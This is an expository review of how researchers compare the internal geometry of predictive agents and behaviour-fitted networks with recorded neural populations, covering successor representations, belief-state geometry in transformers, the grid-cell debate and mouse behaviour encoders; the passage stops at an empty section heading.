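# Comparing the latent states of artificial agents and behaviour-fitted models with neural population geometry

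## What is being compared, and what each comparison can show

Neural population geometry is a branch of neuroscience that treats the joint firing of many neurons as a point in a space and studies the shapes that such points form. Artificial neural networks can be studied the same way, because a network's internal state at each moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Researchers train a network to act in an environment or to predict what comes next, or they fit one to an animal's recorded movements. They then examine how closely the shape of the network's internal activity resembles the shape of activity in a recorded brain region. Researchers hope that a good match will help explain what that region computes.

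Musall, Urai and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition*, described trained networks as "artificial model organisms". Unlike with an animal, the researcher knows every connection and every unit's activity, and can train thousands of networks on one task to see how many different solutions they find. They argued that if a trained network's internal activity explains much of the variance in an animal's neural recordings, the recorded activity is probably related to the animal's performance of the task. Analysing the network should then suggest hypotheses about how the two are related. Their example is grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Networks that learn to track their position from their own movements develop similar responses.

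Researchers who study the internals of AI systems can already access them but have trouble interpreting them, and some have borrowed tools from neuroscience. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. They found that the model represents the running count of characters along curved, low-dimensional surfaces, and they likened its internal features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. But in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied four other ordered quantities, such as bracket depth and indentation, in three open models, and found a one-dimensional curve with place-cell-like tiling only where the model could work out the quantity locally, from the identity of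 the current token (a word or word fragment).

### Three objects in one maze

When a thirsty mouse runs through a branching maze in search of water, a researcher might study the internal state of any of three things.

One is a predictive agent, a program that moves through a simulated copy of the maze and learns, at least in part, to predict what it will observe next, for instance which junction follows a left turn. Its latent state is the vector of its internal activity at one moment, read from a named layer or variable. The choice of layer or variable matters because a single network usually contains several candidates, which may differ in shape.

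Another is a behaviour-fitted model, a network trained on the real mouse's tracked movements without any neural data. This network also has a latent state, which can hold a good deal of information about the animal. *Representing short-term movement to reveal animal identity and learning progress* (2026) studied rats in a maze. A readout from a network's representation of a short stretch of movement identified the correct rat in 84% of 105,882 held-out time windows. When the researchers removed the maze layout from the input, the figure was 71%. The network found the information that identifies each rat in the rat's movement, so a high score of this kind is not evidence that the rat's brain holds the same vector.

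The latent state is the whole vector, and most of its entries have no agreed meaning. It also differs from what Musall and colleagues call a latent behavioural variable, which is a single quantity, such as accumulated evidence or confidence, that a researcher infers from choices with a model of the task.

The third is the population activity of the mouse's neurons. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, imaged about 600 hippocampal neurons per session while mice ran along a virtual track. Roughly 27% of them had a place field, a stretch of the track where the cell was most active. These neurons are a sample of the region, and the sample differs from mouse to mouse. No neuron in one mouse has an exact counterpart in another, let alone in a network with sixteen or sixty-four units.

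### From firing rates to points

The standard way round this problem begins by giving each neuron an axis. Suppose that a researcher records three neurons and averages their firing, in spikes per second, at three places in the maze (the numbers are invented):

| Place | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Left arm | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Right arm | 10 | 2 | 5 |

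Each row is a point in a three-dimensional space. Going from the junction to the left arm changes the three rates by −4, 3 and 0, so the distance between those points is √(16 + 9) = 5. The junction and the right arm are also 5 apart, and the two arms are about 9.1 apart. The calculation is the same for 600 neurons, where the space has 600 axes, and for latent states, where units replace neurons.

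As the mouse runs, its population state traces a path through this space, called a trajectory. Because neurons' firing is correlated, trajectories tend to stay within a small part of the space. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) distinguishes two terms for that part that many papers use interchangeably. A subspace is a flat slice that a linear method, such as principal component analysis, identifies as holding most of the variance. The paper reserves "manifold" for a structure that recurs across sessions, animals or splits of the data, has a curved or topological form that a linear projection misses, and demonstrably constrains the activity. *A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich and Narain) focuses on the last requirement, defining the manifold as the set of collective states available to a population, given its wiring and the behaviour it is engaged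 in.

In what follows, "manifold" has the looser sense of a lower-dimensional surface on or near which the points lie. Whether a given surface meets the stricter criteria has to be established with evidence. "Lower-dimensional" refers to the surface's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of axes needed to describe the whole surface. *Neural manifolds*, an essay in The Transmitter, gives the example of a bowl in a three-neuron space, which has an embedding dimension of three but an intrinsic dimension of two. A manifold has few intrinsic dimensions compared with the number of neurons, but it may curve through nearly all of the available axes.

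### Geometry, topology and dynamics

The representational geometry of a population is the arrangement of its points, defined by the distances and angles between them. In the toy example, it is the triangle fixed by the distances 5, 5 and 9.1. A dissimilarity matrix is a table of such distances for every pair of conditions. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) explain in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* that the matrix leaves out the roles of individual neurons. A researcher can therefore compare systems that share no units, such as two mice or a mouse and a network, provided that they all went through the same conditions, which in the maze means the same places or the same turns.

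Topology keeps less information, recording only which points are neighbours, whether they form one connected piece, and whether there are holes. A simple version counts two points as neighbours if they are closer than a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 6, the junction neighbours both arms but the arms do not neighbour each other, which matches the layout of the maze. Stretching the points apart or bending the sheet they lie on does not change the topology, as long as nothing tears or joins. Head direction gives a ring because it returns to its start after a full turn, and grid-cell activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

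Lin and Kriegeskorte argue that the coarser description is sometimes preferable. Once a population separates two conditions perfectly, moving them further apart does not improve the separation, so differences among large distances may be specific to one brain. Differences among very small distances may be noise. But discarding all the distance information makes it harder to distinguish two regions with different functions if they differ mainly in their distances.

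How well a system can use its latent state may also depend more on the state's local shape than on its overall layout. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) examines networks that learn to predict the consequences of actions, and a planner that reaches a distant goal by following latent distance over many short steps. In two mazes and a reaching task, the three training methods with the most jagged latent paths were also the three weakest at planning. One method planned well towards hard goals in a U-shaped maze even though its latent distances barely tracked distances in the maze. A plot in which the latent states look like a map of the maze is therefore weak evidence about how well the agent can plan with them.

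Dynamics is the rule that takes the state at one moment to the state at the next. Knowing the distances between states, or which states are neighbours, is not enough to determine it. For example, two populations could have states that form the same ring. In one, the state stays wherever an input leaves it, which would suit a memory for heading. In the other, the state moves round the ring at a steady pace, which would suit a clock. If the researcher pools the points and ignores their order in time, the two look identical.

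Bayones and colleagues describe a similar case in real recordings, from an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2018) on the production of timed intervals. In the part of the activity that scaled with the interval, trajectories for short and long intervals lay on top of one another once the experimenters rescaled time. The state followed nearly the same path for each interval but moved along it at different speeds.

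Systems can also differ in geometry while sharing the same dynamics. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, simulated a ring attractor, a network that can hold its state at any point of a ring, and deformed the ring without breaking it. Their measure of dynamics did not distinguish the deformed versions from one another, but it detected the change when they opened the ring into a line.

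### What each pairing can support

Comparing an agent with a behaviour-fitted model means comparing two artificial networks. If they share an architecture and a training objective and differ only in the paths from which they learned, a similarity between their latent geometries shows that the mouse moved through the maze in a way that leads this kind of network to develop this kind of geometry. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison without using recordings of the mouse's neurons, so it calls its mouse result a "model-based prediction" about neural activity.

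Testing such a prediction requires neural recordings, which can show whether the hippocampal population in this maze has the arrangement found in the network. The comparison is worth running because the prediction could turn out to be false. How to interpret a match depends on the type of network. A match with an agent suggests that learning to predict the next junction is enough to produce the arrangement, without a built-in map. A match with a behaviour-fitted model suggests that the animal's movements carry information about its neural activity, and the researcher can then test whether each mouse's model fits that mouse's neurons better than it fits another's.

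The structure of the maze could also explain either match. Bayones and colleagues distinguish manifolds that arise because the circuit's own dynamics confine the activity from manifolds that inherit their form from the variable the population encodes. In the second case, almost any system that tracks position in a branching maze will have a branching manifold, so a mouse and an agent may match only because both track position.

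*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines the inference from a match between model and brain to a claim about how the brain works. An abstract of the argument, which the University of Basel (2021) posted for an event, classifies this inference as affirming the consequent: if the brain worked as the model does, the two would match; they match; so the brain works as the model does. The conclusion does not follow because other mechanisms could produce the same match, and proofs show this for geometry.

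A mechanism consists of the parts, connections and operations that produce a behaviour. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) contrasts research that looks for mechanisms in circuit elements and their connectivity with research that looks for them in manifolds and the dynamics on those manifolds. In either case, testing a claim about mechanism means changing something and observing the effect on behaviour.

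Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, show how much silencing neural activity can add to recording it. They trained two groups of rats to find buried food in the same arena. One group had to rely on landmarks around the arena, and the other on directions relative to their own bodies. Imaging revealed place cells in both groups, with a somewhat higher proportion in the landmark group. Place fields were similar in size and stability. The researchers then trained new rats in the same two ways and used light to silence part of the hippocampus while each rat waited in the start box. Accuracy fell in the landmark group and held steady in the other. A map-like latent state might well have matched recordings from either group to some degree, but the match score would not have shown that only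 the landmark group needed this activity to find the food accurately.

Silencing a region removes every pattern in it at once, so it cannot show which pattern mattered. Robinson and colleagues instead selectively activated place cells with fields in the reward zone, where the mouse normally earned sugar water, while the mouse was still partway along the virtual track. About 14 of the targeted cells responded in a typical session, and the mice began to lick early. Licking did not increase when they activated cells with fields near the start of the track, or when they activated a larger number of neurons that were not place cells. The location that the cells signalled therefore affected the mouse's behaviour.

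Neither experiment changed the geometry while leaving the rest of the activity in place. A study by Sadtler and colleagues, described in The Transmitter, came closer. The experimenters used a brain-computer interface to set the rule that turned a monkey's neural activity into behaviour, which let them see which patterns of activity the monkey could produce. They found that the manifold constrained these patterns.

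## Choosing a predictive agent and the internal state to read

To compare an agent with a brain, a researcher has to decide what the agent will learn to predict and which of its internal variables to read as its latent state. Either decision can change the geometry the researcher finds.

Prediction is a popular training objective because a network trained to predict can form a map of its environment without being given one. Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, demonstrated this with a card game. An agent occupies one of 25 states on a square lattice. In each state it sees a particular set of five cards, which the researchers drew at random, so the cards carry no information about which states are neighbours. At every step the agent stays put or moves north, south, east or west.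 A small network receives the current cards and the chosen move and predicts the next cards. When the researchers plotted the activity of the trained network's hidden layer along its two main axes of variation, the lattice appeared, even though the network could have solved the task by memorising all 125 combinations of state and move.

Their explanation starts from the fact that different inputs can require the same prediction. The hidden activity for state s and move a is tanh(w_s + w_a + b), where w_s and w_a are learned vectors for the state and the move, b is a learned constant, and tanh squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1. Let s′ be the state directly north of s. An agent that moves north from s will next see the cards of s′, and so will an agent that is already at s′ and stays there. If the network gives both cases the same hidden activity, then

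w_s′ − w_s = w_N − w_0,

where w_N is the vector for moving north and w_0 the vector for staying put. The right-hand side does not depend on s, so every step north shifts the state's vector by the same amount. The same is true of the other directions, and the states therefore form a lattice, apart from the distortion that tanh adds.

This argument holds only if training merges the two cases, as it did in all of the simulations. A network that stored them separately could predict the cards just as well without forming a map. Recanatesi and colleagues also withheld the moves from the network, and it still developed a distorted lattice, because neighbouring states tend to follow one another in the sequence.

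### The successor representation

One kind of predictive map has an exact formula. The successor representation describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. In their review, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define its entry M(s, s̃) as the expected number of future visits to s̃ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits counting for less. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each further step reduces the weight of a visit. Then

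M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + … = T(I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

Take the maze with a junction and two arms, and a mouse that picks an arm at random, returns to the junction and picks again. With γ = 0.5, the successor representation is:

| Starting from | Junction | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Left arm | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Right arm | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

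The two arms have identical rows because the mouse's future is the same from either one. If these rows were latent states, both arms would be at the same point. Another common version of the formula, I + γM, also counts the mouse's current visit. This places the arms 1.41 apart, further than either is from the junction (1.08).

The numbers also depend on the mouse's behaviour. If it turned left nine times out of ten, the junction's row would change to 0.67, 1.20 and 0.13, even in the same maze.

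An agent can learn M without knowing T. Carvalho and colleagues describe a rule that, after each move from s to s′, shifts the estimate of M(s, s̃) towards γM(s′, s̃), or towards 1 + γM(s′, s̃) if s′ is s̃. Multiplying M by the reward in each state gives the expected future reward. If the experimenter moves the water to the other arm, the agent can therefore re-evaluate its current policy without relearning M.

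Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in 2017 that the hippocampus encodes a successor representation and that grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplication by M only rescales. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, judge the eigenvectors poor models of grid cells. Many of them form bands or blobs instead of hexagonal grids. Clean grids appear only if the simulated animal wanders at random, whereas real grid cells are less sensitive to how the animal moves.

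### Learning from a stream of observations

Recanatesi and colleagues then used a task closer to an animal's experience. An agent wanders around a square arena of 64 by 64 locations with coloured walls. Five sensors, spread across a 90-degree field of view, measure the distance and colour of the wall. A recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next, receives these readings and the agent's move and predicts the next readings. Its inputs do not include the agent's location, yet individual units come to respond to particular parts of the arena. When the researchers trained the same network to reproduce the current readings instead, its units did not appear to develop this spatial tuning.

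They measured the dimension of the latent states with the participation ratio and with the intrinsic dimension, which they calculated using five estimators. The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component, and it equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n axes. During training the participation ratio rose, while the intrinsic dimension stayed level or fell, and by the end the participation ratio was about 3.5 times as large. They attribute the rise to the variety of the observations, which spreads the states over many axes, and the low intrinsic dimension to the moves, which connect each state to its neighbours in only a few directions. Someone who measured only the participation ratio would have concluded that the network was moving away from a low-dimensional map.

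After training, the first three principal components of the latent state encoded the agent's position, and the next two encoded its heading. The first three explained about 35% of the variance, so a plot of them clearly shows the arena but leaves out almost two-thirds of the variance.

To check whether prediction was responsible, the researchers trained 50 smaller networks on each objective. The predictive networks had lower intrinsic dimension, and a linear readout recovered position from them more easily. This advantage holds at least for linear measures, but the other networks may encode position in a form that is harder to extract. A network trained to predict the movements of a simulated arm also learned to represent the arm's two joint angles, so the effect is not confined to navigation.

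Later models apply the same idea to the hippocampus with more biological detail. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network of 2,048 units, each of which either excites or inhibits the others, as real neurons do. Half of the units directly receive a partly masked observation, the agent's speed and how far it has just turned. The network has to predict the next observation in full. In the main trained network, the researchers counted 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. They suggest that filling in masked input favours place-like units, because the network has to settle on one valid location, and that predicting the effect of a movement favours grid-like units.

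In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a network predict the future of both an agent and its partner. Some units responded to the partner's location, much like "social place cells" in the hippocampus. Silencing 20 units tuned to the distance between the two agents made the network worse at predicting that distance than silencing random units did.

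### Working out the geometry before training

In all of these models, researchers learn what the latent states look like by training a network and then examining it. If the data come from a known random process, they can calculate in advance the arrangement that an optimal predictor needs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for hidden Markov models, processes that move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state. On seeing a symbol x, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule:

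η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". An observer who joins at an unknown point begins with the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Seeing a 0 changes this to (⅓, ⅔, 0), because the 0 is twice as likely to have been the fixed one as the random one. If a 1 follows, the belief becomes (0, 0, 1). The observer now expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, just as at the start, but the two beliefs are 0.82 apart because they imply different probabilities for later symbols.

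Shai and colleagues argue that a network should represent these two situations differently even if it is trained only to predict the next symbol, because the difference will affect its predictions later in the sequence. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that distances between belief states are also meaningful, since two histories that lead to nearby states must lead to similar predictions about the future.

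They tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes a vector called the residual stream through its layers, and each layer adds to it. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the optimal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the final 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs found a plane in which the same fractal appeared. The controls are important because the regression used the fractal as its target. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still recovered the shape in the remaining 80%, and when they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and activations, the shape collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

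In Mess3, though, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear regression can determine which of them a network represents. Shai and colleagues' other main process is more informative because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed distances between the optimal beliefs (R² = 0.95) but only loosely followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

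In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states in six open language models not trained for the task. They showed each model sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. At the best layer, a linear readout of the belief state reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out positions. However, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the main example, were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols. Its activations therefore contained information about the process that its output did not fully use.

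Good prediction does not guarantee this geometry. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the 36-belief process perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. The theory specifies what information an optimal predictor must retain, while the linear arrangement is an experimental finding about networks trained by gradient descent.

### Which state to read

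The same experiments show how much the choice of layer can matter. The Mess3 fractal was visible in the final layer, where most researchers would look first. For the 36-belief process, Shai and colleagues could not recover the geometry from any single layer, including the final one, but they could when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. They suggest that the final layer has to produce only the next symbol, so by that point a network can have discarded distinctions that do not affect that symbol. In the language models, the best layer ranged from early to late, depending on the model and the process.

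An agent that acts has more internal states to choose from, including its memory, a value layer that estimates future reward, and a policy layer that selects the action. Suppose that a recurrent agent has just left the junction of the maze by a random turn, that water is equally likely in both arms, and that the arms look different. If the agent's memory does not receive its own moves as input, it has no information about which arm the agent is in until the next observation arrives, so the two arms share a latent state until then and separate afterwards. The value layer needs only a single number, which is the same in both arms, and the policy layer needs only "go back" in either arm. Both layers could retain the difference between the arms, but the task does not require them to. The same agent might therefore match hippocampal recordings well if the researcher reads its memory and badly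 if the researcher reads its policy layer.

Timing also affects the labels. In the card game, the hidden activity is organised by the state the agent is about to reach. In the arena, the network's activity was centred roughly one step ahead of the agent's current position. Labelling each latent state with the current position will therefore blur the map by about a step.

The researcher's choice of units also matters. In Wang and colleagues' network, most of the grid-like units are among those without external input, so reading only the half that receives external input would miss most of them. Fang and colleagues found grid-like units in the part of their system that tracks an agent's own movement, and units tuned to the partner in a separate part that combines information about the two agents.

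Sometimes the relevant variable is a subspace of a layer's activations rather than a set of units. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other. A predictor could track every combination of the agents' hidden states jointly, or it could keep a separate belief about each agent. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has three possible actions, the joint version needs 26 dimensions and the separate version needs 10. The transformers learned the separate version, with each agent's belief in its own subspace, and linear readouts recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

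A readout can succeed even if the network never uses the information. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore replaced the belief in one subspace with the one a different sequence would have produced. The resulting change in the transformer's predictions closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and a perfect response. The intervention did not work for every process they tried, but where it does work, it is much better evidence than a high R² that the network uses the chosen state.

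### Grid cells and the choice of target

The longest-running debate about how design choices shape latent states concerns grid cells, which fire at locations that form a triangular lattice. A rodent's grid cells fall into only a handful of modules, and the cells within a module share the same lattice spacing and orientation. Experiments link grid cells to path integration, the tracking of one's position from one's own movements. If networks trained only to path-integrate developed grid cells, that would suggest the brain has them because it needs to solve this task.

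In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in an agent trained to navigate. The units were in a layer with heavy dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Their own networks produced much cleaner hexagonal grids, and they offered a theory of why.

The theory depends on the target code, which is the form in which the network has to report its position. Banino and colleagues had used simulated place cells with Gaussian place fields. Sorscher and colleagues used a difference of Gaussians instead, a central bump surrounded by a shallow trough. The strength of each spatial frequency k in such a profile, along one dimension, is

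f(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2),

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the bump, and α_I and σ_I those of the trough. Without the trough, f is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to no repeating pattern. If the trough is twice as wide as the bump and half as high, the two terms cancel at k = 0, and f peaks at a wavelength of about 6.5 times the bump's width. A network that has to reproduce this code efficiently concentrates on patterns near that wavelength. Sorscher and colleagues showed that when firing rates cannot be negative, hexagonal patterns win out over square ones.

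In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued that the grids come from this choice of target and not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the target code and many other settings. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned to path-integrate, and only about 10% of those had grid-like activity. Even one grid-like unit was enough for a network to count. They had also focused on settings that had produced grids before, so the figure may well overstate how often grids would appear across all reasonable designs.

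The differences between target codes are more informative than the overall share. Networks that had to report coordinates, or that had Gaussian place cells as their target, learned the task without developing grids. Grids appeared with a narrow set of difference-of-Gaussians targets and with a variant, the difference of softmaxes, which rescales the values to sum to one across the place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the software behind several earlier papers used this variant, although the papers described an ordinary difference of Gaussians. The width of the target's bump also set the spacing of the grids, as the formula implies, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several fields of varying size, as real ones have, the networks still tracked position accurately but did not develop grids.

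Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids emerge reliably in the range of settings where their theory predicts them. Schaeffer and colleagues had already sampled that range densely with difference-of-Gaussians targets. Of 1,086 networks, one scored better than the difference-of-softmaxes networks, but two others that differed from it only in random seed did not. In a further response, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

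Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for fine-tuning is fatal, since the brain could use the right settings. They are more concerned about the shape of the target, because Gaussian curves fit real place cells better than differences of Gaussians do. They also point out that models that encode position efficiently without path integration can produce hexagonal patterns, but these patterns fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, unlike those of real grid cells. Adding path integration aligns the two groups. This evidence suggests that the hexagons themselves come from the difference-of-Gaussians target.

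Dorrell and Whittington argue that to form several modules, as the brain does, a model also needs an objective that stops rewarding it for separating positions further once they are well separated. They know of only two models that produce multiple aligned modules without having them built in, and both use such an objective.

Wang and colleagues' network partly answers the objection about targets because it predicts sensory observations rather than reproducing simulated place cells. But its grid-like units still depend on other choices. When the researchers allowed units to both excite and inhibit, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and when they let the network learn a constant offset for each unit, none remained. Ten networks that differed only in their random seed had 30 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units barely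 varied. All the grids belonged to a single module. Fang and colleagues also report grid-like units, which they say emerge without explicit spatial supervision, but their network predicts the agent's future position and heading.

Some designers build grid-like patterns into their models. In *Vector Quantization in the Brain*, Peng, Dong and Wu (2025) built a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) whose latent states are bumps of activity that move around a torus. The bumps produce grid-like patterns before any training, so a resemblance to grid cells in this model would not be evidence of what prediction alone produces.

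A network may develop convincing grid-like units without using them to track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks that had developed both grid-like units and units with striped firing patterns. The networks could path-integrate without the grid-like units, and the striped units appeared to do the tracking. In the circuit models that best match the connections measured in the brain, however, grid cells are essential for path integration.

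## Fitting a model to an animal's behaviour

A behaviour-fitted model learns from a record of what an animal did, including its mistakes, whereas a predictive agent learns from a task that its designer chose. The mistakes can matter when the model is later compared with neurons. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the full distribution of responses in a cognitive task, including errors. The resulting dynamics predicted qualitative features of neural recordings from macaques. Networks trained to perform the task as well as possible, or fitted to only a few summary measures of behaviour, did not predict these features.

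### Models of choices and goals

The smallest models predict an animal's next choice from its earlier ones. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, studied tasks in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward switch without warning. On each trial, the network receives the previous action, the state that followed it and the reward. It updates its units and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises

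L = −Σ log P(aₜ | everything before trial t),

where aₜ is the action the animal took. The latent state is the activity of the units, which summarises the animal's history in the task.

For each animal, the researchers divided the trials into ten parts, tested on one part at a time and used the rest for training and for choosing settings. In every dataset, the best network predicted held-out choices better than any of the classical models they tried, which update values or beliefs by hand-written rules. Two units were enough to model two monkeys that had completed 15,500 trials between them. Some of the gains were small, but the researchers also found rules in the networks that the classical models lacked. After an unrewarded choice, the two-unit network moved the value of the chosen option towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. With this rule added, a classical model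 predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an animal acts to collect reward and infers the reward from its path. In a common version, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp Q(s, a), with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the unknown reward, γ discounts later rewards, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Fitting means finding the r that makes the recorded actions most probable.

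A single fixed reward poorly describes a mouse that drinks, goes home and then explores. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) therefore models the reward as a mixture of maps whose weights change over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small number of hidden modes, each with its own reward map. Its data came from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze of 127 nodes, where one port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ke, Wu and colleagues cut the record into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and held out 20% of them. Three modes fitted best: seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring mode, a mouse already at the port gained more inferred reward by leaving (1.0) than by staying (0.4), which makes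 sense when the port has just given water.

The latent state in such a model is the probability of each mode. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) used a recurrent network to infer these probabilities. On the same maze data, its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method. This corresponds to raising the typical probability of a recorded action from about 0.48 to 0.52. However, the network's input at each step includes that step's action, so the score may partly measure how well the model explains an action it has already received.

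### Models of posture and movement

Other models take the tracked positions of body parts as input. In *MICE*, Su, Li and Wu (2026) trained an encoder on up to 12 points per mouse. They hid stretches of the recording and trained the encoder to fill in the missing positions and to predict histograms of the mouse's movements over short and long windows. The loss is the squared error of the positions plus the mismatch between the predicted and actual histograms. The first stage encodes each mouse separately, giving a latent state of 96 numbers at each time step. A second stage adds information about the other mice. To test the encoder, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier to identify behaviours from the latent states.

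Simple statistics can score higher than a learned encoder on this test, so a good score does not show that the encoder learned much. Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, compared several encoders with simple statistics of the same tracked points, such as means over windows of different lengths. On CalMS21, a set of videos of paired mice labelled for attack, investigation and mounting, a linear classifier scored 79.7 out of 100 with the simple statistics, 75.9 with the encoder hBehaveMAE and 56.6 with the encoder BAMS. Only HiDRA, which its designers built for pairs of mice and trained on data that included CalMS21, did better than the simple statistics, at 83.2.

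The ranking also depended on the classifier. With a classifier that could combine information over time, the raw positions and velocities scored 85.0, and Chen could not distinguish trained BAMS from BAMS with random weights. An encoder's score may therefore come mostly from the poses and the classifier.

Timing is another problem when comparing such latent states with neural activity. Su and colleagues' encoder uses both past and future frames, and hBehaveMAE's state for a given frame uses data from up to 30 seconds before and after it. The vector for one moment can thus contain information about events that have not yet happened, which makes it a poor model of what the brain represents at that moment.

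An imitation controller makes a simulated body reproduce an animal's recorded movements. It receives the body's current posture and velocity and the animal's next recorded poses, and outputs forces for the joints or muscles. A physics simulator then computes the resulting movement. Researchers train the controller with reinforcement learning to keep the simulated body close to the tracked one, and test it on recordings not used in training. Its latent state is the hidden activity between the target poses and the motor commands. Because this activity has to reflect forces and balance, which video does not record directly, it is an attractive candidate for comparison with motor regions of the brain. But the necessary forces depend on the simulated body's masses and joints, so errors in the body can alter the latent geometry.

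### One model per animal or one for all

Fitting a separate model to each animal preserves individual differences but needs a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues' networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the classical models. To reduce the number of trials needed, the researchers trained a larger "teacher" network on all the animals, with a learned vector to identify each one, and then trained a tiny network to match the teacher's probabilities for a single animal. A probability carries more information than a single choice. For one mouse, 350 trials were then enough, compared with 3,000 without the teacher. However, the small network also reflects the behaviour of other animals, which could make individuals look more alike than they are.

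Pooling can also reduce accuracy. Su and colleagues trained each encoder on one dataset at a time and then on six together. The table gives the scores for three of the datasets before and after pooling, with only the first stage of MICE used.

| Encoder | CalMS21 | CRIM13 | MouseLockbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 79.8 → 81.2 | 39.1 → 44.7 | 15.9 → 13.7 |
| hBehaveMAE | 76.1 → 77.7 | 38.3 → 40.4 | 14.6 → 13.2 |
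| BAMS | 75.0 → 59.1 | 41.4 → 29.7 | 13.3 → 12.9 |

Pooling helped MICE and hBehaveMAE on the first two datasets but hurt BAMS badly on both, and it helped none of the three models on the third dataset. The pooled models used a common set of body points while the separate models used each dataset's own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

A shared model makes geometric comparison easier because it places every animal in the same latent space. Separate models have unrelated axes, so a researcher has to align them or compare only distances to test whether two animals differ.

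### Checking predictions on unseen behaviour

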